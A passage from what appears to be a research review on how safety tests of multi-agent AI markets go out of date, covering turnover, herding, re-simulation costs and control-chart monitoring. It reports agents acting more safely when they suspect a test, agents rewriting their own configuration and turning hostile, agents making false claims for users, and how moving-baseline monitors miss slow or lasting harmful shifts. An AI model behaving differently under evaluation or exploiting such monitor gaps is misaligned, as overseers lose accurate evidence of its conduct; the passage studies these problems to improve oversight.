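Because of the same effect, half of the groups include a newcomer before half of the original agents have left. If agents leave at a constant rate and half are gone after time $H$, the share of original agents remaining after time $t$ is $2^{-t/H}$. The share of groups of $k$ agents without a newcomer is $2^{-kt/H}$, which falls to one half at $t=H/k$.

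How much can this change a failure rate? Let $f$ be the rate from the test. Groups without a newcomer still fail at that rate, and groups with one fail at some unknown rate $g$ between 0 and 1. The overall rate changes by

$$f_{\text{new}}-f=A\,(g-f),$$

which can never be more than $A$ in either direction. The table applies this to a tested failure rate of 0.5%, again with 5% of agents replaced. The last column assumes, for illustration, that half the agents are replaced in six months.

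| Group size | Groups with a newcomer | Highest possible failure rate | Time until half the groups have a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6 | 26.5% | 26.9% | 1 month |
| 20 | 64% | 64% | 9 days |

The 26.9% is a worst case that assumes every group with a newcomer fails. If none of them failed, the failure rate would be about 0.4%, slightly below the original rate.

The collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues ran gives an idea of how far the actual effect can fall below the limit. One Qwen agent made Gemini groups fail in 63% of games, and two made them fail every time. If Qwen agents replaced 5% of a large Gemini population, about 18% of groups would fail (assuming that more than two Qwen agents are as bad as two), compared with a limit of 26.5%. In a Claude Haiku population, where a single Qwen agent did no harm, the same replacement would make at most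 about 3% of groups fail. That is the share of groups with two or more Qwen agents, and those groups may not fail either.

The limit is more useful for working out how much a population can change before a guarantee no longer holds. An operator who knows nothing about the newcomers, but needs to be certain that the failure rate is within two percentage points of the test result, can let them replace only about 0.34% of the agents, or one in 300, when groups have six members. For a test of single agents, the figure is one in 50.

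All this depends on three assumptions, and the failure rate can exceed the limit if any of them is wrong:

- Groups form at random from a large population. In a market of 40 agents with two replaced, 28% of random groups of six contain a newcomer, slightly more than the formula gives. A popular newcomer would turn up in more groups still.
- The remaining agents behave as they did in the test. If they have accumulated memories or adapted to the newcomers, groups without a newcomer may fail more often too.
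- Only the members of a group determine what happens in it. In the booking market, all agents compete for the same tables, so the whole market is one group and a single newcomer is enough to affect it.

Real turnover can be fast. *Form Without Function* found a dropout rate of 92.7% over 40 days on Moltbook. If agents had left at a steady rate and a newcomer had taken every vacant place, half of the agents would have been new after 11 days, and half of all random groups of six would have included a newcomer after less than two days. Newcomers did not replace Moltbook's dropouts one for one, and its agents do not meet at random, so these figures only illustrate what such turnover could do.

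### Rounds, tokens and generations

The experiments on memory, mixed populations and adaptation do report when changes appeared, but they count time in different units.

| Study | What could change | Length of the experiment | When the change appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, office assistants | Memory | About 4,000 interactions in each generated history | Gradually, with checks every 200 interactions; not at all for short-term memory |
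| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, agents on a user's computer | Memory | 20,000 tokens of filler | Between 0 and 20,000 tokens |
| Shao and colleagues, customer service | Memory | 100 rounds of conversation | After round 60 |
| Akkil and colleagues | Behaviour of whole towns, including a mixed one | 15 days | Within the first week; one town died out within four days |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Shared conventions | Rounds of a naming game | By round 15 for three of four models |
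| Willis and colleagues | Users' choice of agent | 2,000 generations | Not reported; the results describe the last 100 generations |

Converting these figures into weeks requires facts about the deployment that no simulation contains. An agent that handles 20 bookings a day takes 200 days to reach 4,000 interactions, while one that handles 1,000 a day takes four. The number of tokens in an agent's memory depends on how much the software records after each booking and how much of that a summariser later removes, so two agents with the same workload can fill their memories at very different speeds.

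Generations are the hardest unit to convert to calendar time, because each one is a round of users deciding whether to copy someone else. The market of contributors and free riders in the earlier example collapsed after 14 generations. That would take 14 weeks if users reconsidered their agent weekly, or 14 months if they did so monthly, and it would never happen if they didn't reconsider at all.

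Even counting in days can mislead, because some agents act much more often than others. The towns ran on New York time, and the two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions between them in 15 days, or about 270 each per day. A booking agent that takes 30 actions a day would need four and a half months to take as many actions as one of them did.

Several of these causes also act at once and affect each other, so knowing each rate separately would not be enough to work out the combined rate. For a single cause, it makes more sense to state the shelf life in the unit that drives the change, such as "up to 2,000 bookings per agent", than in weeks.

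### How much two identical populations can differ

Reid and colleagues note that a multi-agent system started twice from the same state will not always produce the same outcome. We therefore need to know how much a result would vary between such runs before we can call it stale.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues measured how large these differences can be. They adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose music with or without seeing what others had downloaded. In their version, agents took turns picking four titles from a list of 48 unfamiliar songs, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. Each of the other 16 had 720 agents, who could see how many recommendations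 every song had received so far. In half of these 16, the list was also sorted by popularity.

Unpredictability was the average difference between two worlds in a song's share of all recommendations. It was close to zero when agents could not see each other's choices. Two random halves of the same population, 720 agents each, recommended almost the same songs. When agents saw the counts, unpredictability rose for all 13 models, although the songs, the model and the instructions were the same in every world.

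The difference came largely from the first few agents. With sorted lists, the correlation between a song's share among the first 30 agents and its share among the later ones ranged from 0.79 to 0.998, depending on the model. With Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model tested, a song's success depended almost entirely on which agents happened to go first. That correlation was 0.998, while the correlation with the songs' popularity in the independent world was only 0.118.

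The agents' worlds also did not reliably correct themselves. In the human experiment, popularity moved closer to people's independent preferences in the second half of 15 out of 16 worlds. Among the agents, it changed little on average with sorted lists, with a mean change close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues say correction might still occur in longer runs.

The deployed market is itself only one run, so it can differ from the test on its first day, and continue to differ, without the test result having gone stale. Suppose that across repeated simulations of an unchanged booking market, the share of hoarded tables varies with a standard deviation of three percentage points (an invented figure). The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times3\approx4.2$ points, so a gap of less than about eight points could easily be chance. An operator who ran the test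 only once cannot work out this threshold.

A smaller difference is probably enough to indicate a real change when a market is compared with its own past than when it is compared with its simulation. In the song experiment, early leaders tended to stay ahead, so each world seems to have varied less over time than the worlds differed from one another. If hoarding suddenly spreads in a market that had been free of it for months, that is stronger evidence of a real change than an equally large difference between a market and its simulation. This is an inference from the correlations, since the study did not include a direct comparison of the two kinds of variation.

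The size of the effect will not carry over to other settings. Each world ran on a single model, and its agents acted once and never talked to each other. More capable models were also more predictable. With sorted lists, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than humans, so current models may herd less on a task this simple. Hashemi and colleagues expect that harder tasks, social pressure and incentives could increase herding.

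### Results that last

Agents in a live population do not necessarily pick up each other's habits. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tracked the meaning of posts by agents on Moltbook and found that it generally shifted only modestly. Each agent drifted in its own direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the group's average as towards it. The most active agents drifted least, though this may be partly a statistical effect if their averages included more posts. Such drift can leave the population's average almost unchanged, so a result about the average may stay valid longer than results about individual agents. The study did not examine whether the agents acted safely.

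One likely reason for this stability is that an agent's character is written down in a file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites earlier research on Moltbook which found that agents' behaviour depends mainly on their configuration file, SOUL.md, and much less on other agents' reactions. The agents are highly sensitive to edits of that file, so a test of their default behaviour could stay valid for a long time and then go stale within a minute of an edit. Some agents have permission to rewrite the file themselves, and in documented cases this led to personality changes and hostile behaviour.

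Populations can also return to the same kind of end state, as the simulated towns did in repeated runs. The five set-ups ended in a few distinct conditions, such as stable self-government or extinction. The finding that a town of Grok agents collapses will therefore probably stay valid longer than the finding that 4.6% of its agents' actions are violations. Likewise, in the study by Willis and colleagues, the finding that large groups face greater risk held up better than the exact shares of each agent.

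In the towns, the kind of outcome was essentially fixed within the first week of the 15 days. Akkil and colleagues conclude that predicting it from early data looks feasible, but they based this on completed runs and did not test a prediction made in advance. How well the first week's daily violation rate would have predicted the second week's also depended on the town. In the Gemini town, total violations rose almost in a straight line to the end, so the forecast would have been good. In the mixed town, violations rose quickly and then levelled off, so the forecast would have been far too high.

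## Can repeating the simulation keep the result current?

An operator whose test result has gone stale can replace it by re-simulation. For the booking market six months after launch, this takes six steps:

1. Estimate today's composition. The operator counts which models, versions and configurations take part, and weights them by how often they act. A small sample can miss newcomers: a model that makes 1% of bookings is absent from a random sample of 100 bookings about 37% of the time.
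2. Copy the memories. The operator takes a snapshot of each agent's memory and replaces customers' personal details. If it can't obtain a memory, it lets a copy of the agent work through a plausible history.
3. Update the tools and the environment, including the booking rules and the number of tables, and cut every connection through which the copies could reserve real tables.
4. Run the old and the new population under matched conditions, with the same customers, the same tables and the same length of run.
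5. Compare their hoarding rates.
6. Let the new population run on, to see whether it changes later.

The operator has to rerun the old population because the environment has changed too. If only the new agents ran and hoarding rose, either the agents or the new booking rules could be the cause. Running the old agents under the new rules separates the two effects.

Events outside the market can also distort the comparison. Akkil and colleagues gave their simulated towns live weather, news and internet access, but researchers can switch these off so that two runs differ only in their models. The towns also ran in real time. At that speed, a 15-day simulation describes the population as it was 15 days before the result arrives, so a useful simulation has to run faster than the market it copies.

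### How well updated simulations have predicted

The best evidence on updated simulations comes from single models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next response. A grading model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses, and the researchers then repeated the count on real traffic from the newer model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has started using the method in its safety reviews.

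For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The simulation was closer to the true rate in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. In the 11 categories where the true rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. Repeating the simulation is therefore most useful when rates have changed substantially, which the operator usually doesn't know in advance.

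The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old inputs mattered too: conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave forecasts that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ones. (The older conversations came from a public dataset with different users, so age may not explain the whole gap.)

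A population is harder to simulate this way, because the method generates only one response and nobody reacts to it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of a chat, but a market test is meant to measure how agents react to each other. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rerunning recorded cases under a new model with the recorded tool outputs, which has the same limitation. If the new model made a booking agent reserve earlier, the agent's rivals would still make their recorded moves.

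Tools that change something are also hard to simulate. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes simulated tests of customer-service agents, replaces such tools with invented responses and leaves their lasting effects untested. Williams and colleagues had more success with internal coding agents by having a language model imitate the tools. They gave this model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. When another model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids and close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation.

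### On a calendar or after a change

An operator can rerun the test at fixed intervals or whenever something changes. Reruns at fixed intervals can catch unannounced changes, but only after a delay. If changes happen at random times and the operator reruns the test every three months, the next rerun begins, on average, six weeks after a change.

Frequent reruns also produce false alarms. A comparison at the usual 5% level flags a difference one time in 20 when there is none. If the market never changed, twelve independent monthly comparisons would raise at least one false alarm in 46% of years ($1-0.95^{12}$). The operator can use a stricter threshold, but then each comparison needs more simulation runs to detect a real change.

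A rerun prompted by a change is more likely to find a different result, and the operator can often do it before the change takes effect, such as when moving its own agents to a new model. But the operator has to know about the change. The change log had no entry for the largest jump in the quality of Zara, the interviewing agent. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates was larger within one model's deployment than between neighbouring deployments, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. An operator that retests only at releases could miss much of this variation.

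It seems sensible to run a full comparison before every known change and a smaller one on a regular schedule, and to use live monitoring to trigger extra reruns.

### What it costs to notice a doubling

Suppose that hoarding occurred in 1% of simulated days at launch and the operator wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two rates, the number of independent runs needed for each population is about

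$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.85\times0.0295}{0.01^2}\approx2{,}315 .$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The original test had 300 runs, and comparing two sets of that size would detect the doubling less than one time in five.

| Old rate | New rate | Runs per population |
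|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Counting agents instead of runs would save money, since 58 runs of a 40-agent market already contain 2,320 agents. But agents in the same run are not independent samples, as Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi note in *Trilemma* (2026). If $\rho$ is the correlation between agents in a run, $m$ agents in each of $n$ runs carry as much information as

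$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With $\rho=0.5$, the 2,320 agents are worth only about 113. And if the question is whether hoarding breaks out in the market at all, each run gives one answer, however many agents it contains.

Both populations together need 4,630 runs. Published prices for one run vary widely. *APS* (2026) reports $1.79 for a simulation of 3,000 agents on a cheap model, with eight model calls per agent, and $60.14 for 100,000 agents. *SimCity* (2025), a simulation of a city's economy, puts a 180-step run at about $180, although its figure of $0.25 per step would give only $45. *FutureSim* (2026) reports a price of about $50 or $150, depending on the model, to take an agent through a long replay of world events, though this is not a population test.

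| Type of run | Price per run | Price of 4,630 runs |
|---|---|---|
| *APS*, 3,000 agents | $1.79 | $8,300 |
| *APS*, 100,000 agents | $60.14 | $278,000 |
| *SimCity*, 180 steps | $45–180 | $208,000–833,000 |
| *FutureSim*, one replay | $50–150 | $232,000–695,000 |

For the booking market itself, the closest cost estimate may come from an ordinary safety test. *Risky-Bench* (2026) ran about 1,000 single-agent tasks per model, averaging 20 turns each. It estimates a cost of $50 for the cheapest models and $500 for the most expensive, though the token counts and prices it lists for the most expensive come to about $1,050. If an agent's day in the market resembles one of these tasks, 4,630 runs with 40 agents each would cost between $9,000 and $194,000. A large company could afford that before a major change, but a small one could hardly afford it every month.

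Time can be a problem too. A run with 3,000 agents took 26.5 minutes, so 4,630 such runs in sequence would take 85 days. The operator has to run many at once.

The operator needs fewer runs if they measure a more common behavior that tends to precede hoarding, such as agents holding a table for over an hour. If that happens on 10% of days and the operator wants to notice a rise to 20%, about 200 runs per population are enough. The operator then has to assume that long holds still lead to hoarding as often as they used to, and a newcomer could change how often they do.

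Running the new population forward is a separate expense, and simulating 90 days costs roughly 90 times as much as simulating one. It therefore makes sense to use thousands of short runs to compare the populations as they are now, and a few dozen long runs to look for late changes. If 30 long runs all finish without a collapse, we can be about 95% confident that collapses happen in no more than a tenth of such runs, but we can't rule out a lower rate.

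### Replacing the agents with a formula

Once researchers know how agents respond to each other, they may be able to leave out the language models altogether. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated over 10,000 groups of agents, mostly of 32, that discussed a yes-or-no question for eight rounds. The questions were either maths problems or political statements. Each agent exchanged messages with neighbours that its instructions described as friendly or unfriendly. The researchers then fitted a rule for each agent's next answer. With $s_j=1$ if neighbour $j$ currently answers yes and $-1$ if it answers no, the probability that agent $i$ answers yes in the next round is

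$$P(s_i=1)=\sigma\Big(a\sum_{j\,\text{friendly}}s_j+b\sum_{j\,\text{unfriendly}}s_j+g_i\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly neighbours influence the agent, and $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. Running the rule takes a few sums per agent instead of a call to a language model.

One experiment used a mixed group of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the rule's balanced accuracy, in per cent, on questions that the researchers had not used for fitting. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to changed and unchanged answers, so a forecast one round ahead that copies each agent's current answer scores 50. The rule is compared with a simpler one in which agents follow the average of the whole group.

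| Questions | Rule | One round ahead | All eight rounds, from the first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Fitted to neighbours | 81.9 | 70.4 |
| Political | Group average | 57.3 | 56.3 |
| Maths | Fitted to neighbours | 80.0 | 67.4 |
| Maths | Group average | 75.0 | 70.9 |

The rule's accuracy drops by more than ten points when it predicts from its own earlier predictions. On maths questions, the simpler rule does better over the full eight rounds. The results come from a single network and one run per question, so small differences are weak evidence.

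In a population test, however, predicting the mix of group outcomes matters more than predicting every agent's answer, and the rule was better at predicting the mix. In the main experiments, its predicted shares of outcomes, such as a lasting majority or a lasting split, were off by an average of about three percentage points for maths questions and five for political questions.

*Gaussian mixture models as a proxy for interacting language models* (Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler stand-in. Each agent consists of weights on a fixed list of topics and a small memory of numbers. When it receives a message from another agent, it discards the stored number that differs most from the message and recalculates its weights. The paper compares these agents with Llama 2 agents from an earlier experiment, which exchanged views on the prettiest flower. In both systems,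 the agents gathered into camps, formed fewer camps when they could talk to more of the others, and ended up in a single camp if the run was long enough. But in one comparison the simpler agents took about 75 steps to reach two camps, while the Llama agents took about 22. This difference matters because how long a test result stays valid depends on how quickly the agents change.

Neither paper tested a newcomer that was missing from the fitting data. El and colleagues showed that their rule carries over to new questions and, for GPT-4o mini, to new kinds of network, but they had fitted it to data that included both models in the mixed group. The rule's weights differ a lot between models. The pull of a friendly neighbour, $a$, ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 across four models and two types of question. An agent with no leaning of its own and one friendly neighbour who answers yes would also answer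 yes with a probability of 73% at the lowest value and 95% at the highest. On political statements, an unfriendly neighbour pushed GPT-4o mini away but pulled Llama 3.1 slightly closer. An operator who guessed a newcomer's weights from those of the residents could therefore get even the direction of influence wrong. In Wang and colleagues' system, all agents share a fixed list of topics, which cannot represent a newcomer's new strategy.

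In the collective-risk game, for example, a rule fitted only to Gemini agents would have had everyone paying 2 units in the last round. It would therefore have predicted success for a group with one Qwen agent, although most such groups failed. El and colleagues' rule also leaves out memory, because the agents see only the latest messages, and it keeps the network fixed.

Fitted rules are still useful once the operator has done some full runs with the newcomer. The operator can estimate the newcomer's weights from those runs, use the rules to try hundreds of compositions with very little compute, and spend the rest of its budget on full simulations of the ones that look close to failure.

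### What testers cannot copy

An operator's stand-ins for other companies' agents may behave quite differently from the real agents, even if they run on the same model, because those agents' instructions and memories are private.

*Trilemma* gives an idea of how much a hidden instruction can affect agents' behavior. In its simulated company, personal agents assign two tasks to employees, two of whom have said in private messages that they want to avoid a certain colleague. Taraz and colleagues varied one part of the agents' system prompt. When it did not mention confidentiality, 71% of the agents revealed the preference. With a general instruction to keep private matters private, 29% did, and with a strong and specific one, 1% did. But telling agents never to lie on their employee's behalf hardly changed the number that made false claims, which went from 30 to 28 out of 100. An outsider could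 not easily have guessed which of these instructions would change what the agents did.

Private memories can matter as much. In another version of the experiment, an employee's agent could use a movable four o'clock appointment as an excuse to avoid working with the colleague. It explicitly gave the appointment as a reason in 28 of 70 runs. When the researchers removed the employee's wish to avoid the colleague from the messages, the agent took the task in all 62 runs, and in 58 of them it tried to move the appointment or declined it. If a simulation had copied this agent without its private messages, the agent would have looked cooperative.

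Testers can adjust their stand-ins until the simulated market matches the real one in total bookings or overall hoarding, but such a match is a weaker check than it seems. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) reran a large experiment in which people on a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. They tried nine language models in place of the people and continued with a version of Llama 4, which came closest to the human average. Its agents reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling-off.

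Although the overall curve matched, individual agents behaved differently from individual people. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The agents averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of only 6.9 points. They also reacted differently to what their neighbours had just done. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random improved some of the figures but did not correct these reactions. The other models produced very different levels of cooperation, so even the match in the overall curve depended on the choice of model.

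This was an attempt to imitate people, but stand-ins for other companies' agents could fail in the same way. Suppose that ten agents make the same number of bookings each, and 10% of all bookings are hoarded. This could be because every agent hoards a tenth of the time, or because one agent always does and the others never do. If the operator bans the worst agent, hoarding stays at 10% of the remaining bookings in the first case and disappears in the second. A simulation with the wrong mechanism can therefore match today's figures and still wrongly predict the effect of the next change, which is what the operator wanted to know.

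Once a provider switches off a model, nobody outside the company can rerun a population that used it, so step 4 becomes impossible. The operator should run the comparison while both versions are available and keep complete records of the old runs. The operator can't use those records to see how the old agents would respond to a new one, but can use them to apply a new way of counting failures to the old behaviour.

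### Agents that recognise a test

Even a perfect copy of the market would give misleading results if the agents noticed it was a copy. Williams and colleagues had a model classify records of GPT-5.2's behaviour as coming from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. For simulations built from real conversations, this rate and two other measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Reusing material from the deployment seems to remove most of the clues that reveal a test.

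Simulations with an invented world contain more clues that they are tests. Taraz and colleagues report that their agents often said they suspected they were being tested. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents look after a simulated habitat and its crew. Early versions contained equipment readings of zero and placeholder names, which revealed the simulation. The researchers let the equipment run for 24 simulated hours before each test and fixed the other defects. After that, no agent claimed in its reports to be in a simulation, though the paper cautions that the agents may still have had doubts. For the booking market, empty memories in an apparently busy town would be a similar clue, so copying the memories makes the test more convincing as well as more up to date.

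Agents may act more safely when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which has models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The difference was in the same direction for the other two open-weight models. If suspicion causes the difference, simulations make agents look safer than they are. But the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests, and a model might refuse those even if it didn't suspect one. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but then decided that it was probably expected to go ahead, and did.

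Test awareness can also make the measured failure rate too high, because an agent that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July, found that for most of the models tested, a majority of samples included reasoning about whether the internet services the model reached were simulated. According to Taraz and colleagues, the institute's own report describes agents that kept reasoning that they might be in a simulation while acting on the real internet. An operator can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin to the failure rate, because it doesn't know whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

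### The same test too many times

A test can lose its value because developers know it, even if the agents don't recognise it. Suppose a developer tries 20 sets of instructions that all lead to hoarding on 2% of days, and simulates 300 days with each. There is about a 70% chance that at least one set shows hoarding on two days or fewer, an apparent rate of 0.7% or less. If the developer deploys that set and quotes its score, the quoted rate is too low from the start. New runs with the same set would reveal this.

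Rerunning the simulation doesn't help if the developer has tuned the agents to its scenarios. An agent might learn to behave well only on the 40 simulated Fridays in the test. Some scenarios should therefore stay hidden from the people who adjust the agents, and each rerun should include new ones. Drawing the new scenarios from recent traffic, as OpenAI does with its conversations, updates the test and replaces scenarios the agents may have been tuned to.

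### One operator or many

Repeating the simulation works best when one operator controls every agent, as an insurer does with the agents that handle its claims. The insurer has a complete list of these agents, along with their instructions and memories. It can test a new version in a copy of the system before deploying it, so a planned change need not make the result out of date. The remaining unexpected changes come mainly from customers, outside tools and providers that change a model without changing its name.

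In the booking market, an operator that runs 10 of the 40 agents can copy those agents into its simulation but has to guess the other 30. The best it can do is repeat the simulation with several different sets of rivals and report the range of hoarding rates. If the range is narrow, the unknown agents may not matter much. If the range is 1% to 30%, repeating the simulation thousands more times with the same sets of rivals would not narrow it, and the operator needs better information about who is in the market.

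Repeating the simulation works worst in open environments, where the population can change faster than anyone can test it. If agents left steadily at Moltbook's rate, only about 37% of those in a snapshot would remain at the end of a 15-day rerun.

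## Can live monitoring take the place of a test?

Live monitoring doesn't rely on a copy of the population that can go out of date. In the booking market, it covers the 30 agents whose instructions and memories the operator can't obtain, the real customers, and every newcomer from its first booking. It also estimates $p_{\text{now}}$, the true hoarding rate today, from the market itself, so an unrealistic simulation can't distort the estimate.

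The statistician Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that once a language model is in use, people should ask whether its behaviour has changed, not only whether a given answer is good. The law already requires something similar for high-risk systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act makes monitoring after deployment a condition of compliance.

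However, a monitor records only what happens, so one that has run from February to November has no data on New Year's Eve. It can't show what would happen if the platform changed its cancellation rules, whereas testers can simulate both the old and new rules. It also can't prevent the first harm, because it can detect table hoarding only after agents have started doing it.

Operators can limit the initial harm by adding new agents a few at a time and watching what they do. But the first few may do little harm even if a larger number would be harmful, as with Luna agents among Claude Haiku agents in the collective-risk game.

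### How a control chart works

A monitor needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. In Xie's general form, each interaction receives a score $Z_t$ (say, 1 if an agent hoarded and 0 if it didn't), a statistic $W_t$ combines the scores so far, and the alarm comes at the first moment when the statistic passes a threshold $b$:

$$\tau=\inf\{t\ge 1: W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t)>b\}.$$

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays the real ones.

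Hoarding is easy to score once someone has defined it, but agents can also change in ways that nobody thought to score. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a monitor for changes in general. They adapt the control chart, which Walter Shewhart described for factories in 1931:

1. Put the same questions to every agent at regular intervals. A booking agent might have to say how many tables it would reserve for a couple on a busy Friday.
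2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers, using a model that gives similar numbers to answers with similar meanings. If an agent answers the same question several times, take the average.
3. Measure the distance between the answers of every pair of agents, and between each agent's answers now and earlier.
4. Place every agent at every time on a map, so that the distances on the map match the measured ones as closely as possible.
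5. Compare the whole group's positions at different times and reduce them to one number per time. These numbers form a single track for the system.
6. Take the mean $\hat\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_t$ of the track over a baseline period, and raise an alarm when the current reading $S_t$ lies too far away:

$$|S_t-\hat\mu_t|>k\,\hat\sigma_t .$$

If readings are independent and normally distributed, $k=3$ produces a false alarm in about 0.27% of checks. An operator who checks hourly would get one roughly every 15 days, or about one a day with $k=2$.

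The method requires access to the agents, and in the booking market an operator could be sure of questioning only its own ten. It also assumes that the agents' answers match their behavior, but an agent may say it would reserve one table and then reserve three. Because the track describes the whole group, an alarm doesn't show which agent has changed.

### Learning looks like a fault

Helm and colleagues tried the chart on five simulated agents running on GPT-4o mini, with 50 questions. The correct answers to 40 questions never changed, while the answers to the other ten, like the weather or a share price, changed with a probability of 4% per step. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others.

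Agents that kept the first answer they learned soon got only about 20% of the questions with changing answers right, no better than guessing. Agents that gave more weight to recent information did much better, but their answers kept shifting. When the researchers fixed the baseline at steps 100 to 300, the chart repeatedly flagged these agents, although they were only keeping up with changes in the correct answers. With a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps, most readings stayed within the limits.

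The researchers then had one agent start giving a planted answer after step 400. When the agent switched abruptly, the chart with the moving baseline raised several alarms in a row, but harmful change can go unnoticed if it is slow enough.

The researchers ran 100 simulations for each condition to measure how often the chart raises an alarm. They replaced the language model with a simple rule that looks up stored answers, because hundreds of runs with the real model would have cost too much. Faster changes again produced clear peaks in the number of alarms, whether the limit was two, three or five standard deviations.

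Further simulations had up to 100,000 agents, and the chart tracked the answers of a fixed panel of 100. In one of the largest, more than half of the ordinary agents had stored the planted answer by the end, but the chart raised no more alarms than in matched runs without the planted answer. In some other configurations, the alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. The researchers could detect that rise because they had 30 runs with the planted answer and 30 without, whereas an operator has only one market and no unaffected copy to compare it with. However, the stand-in agents passed on planted answers 80% of the time because GPT-4o mini had done so at about that rate, and current models may do so less often.

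These experiments also worked out the track from the complete record, including later steps. A live monitor doesn't have the later steps, so it has to fix its map during some reference period, and any misbehaviour in that period becomes part of the standard for judging everything afterwards.

### A lasting shift at step 400

A moving baseline can lose sight of a change even if nobody intends any harm. Suppose that the booking market's readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At step 400 a provider replaces a model, and the mean jumps to 4 and stays there. The chart uses a 200-step window and $k=3$. Once a share $q$ of the window comes from after the jump, the baseline has

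$$\hat\mu=4q,\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{1+16\,q(1-q)} .$$

| Step | Window from after the jump | Baseline mean | Upper alarm limit | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0% | 0 | 3.0 | 84% |
| 410 | 5% | 0.2 | 4.2 | 43% |
| 420 | 10% | 0.4 | 5.1 | 14% |
| 450 | 25% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 50% | 2.0 | 8.7 | almost 0 |
| 600 | 100% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 0.3% |

By step 600 the window contains only readings from after the jump. The new level has become normal, and the chance of an alarm is back to the ordinary false-alarm rate. In practice the operator has much less than 200 steps. While old and new readings share the window, they look widely scattered, which pushes the limits outwards. Even an enormous jump would stay outside the limits only until the new readings made up a tenth of the window, or for about 20 steps. (Helm and colleagues' approximation leaves out this temporary widening,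 so it is too optimistic about the time available.)

An operator with a moving baseline should therefore keep each alarm open until someone has explained it, and stop updating the baseline in the meantime.

Other types of monitor have the same weakness. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) examined conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence that new data differ from old. They reliably detected only sharp changes, and could come to treat the changed data as normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that this happens because data from after the change gradually enter the comparison pool. It discusses comparing everything with a fixed reference dataset to prevent this. But in a market where agents keep learning, a fixed reference would probably bring back the false alarms.

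### What is proved about the trade-off

Helm and colleagues prove that a moving baseline fully absorbs a lasting shift after one window. The proof assumes that the readings are independent and that the shift moves them all by the same amount without changing their spread. They also prove that a moving baseline cannot guarantee the detection of slow harmful change. This second proof needs further assumptions about how rare extreme readings are and how strongly harmful answers move the track. They state these as conditions and do not derive them from the behaviour of real agents. They also acknowledge that independence fails in their own simulation.

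The paper proves that a fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. If the baseline period was long enough and legitimate learning moves the readings by more than $k$ standard deviations, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

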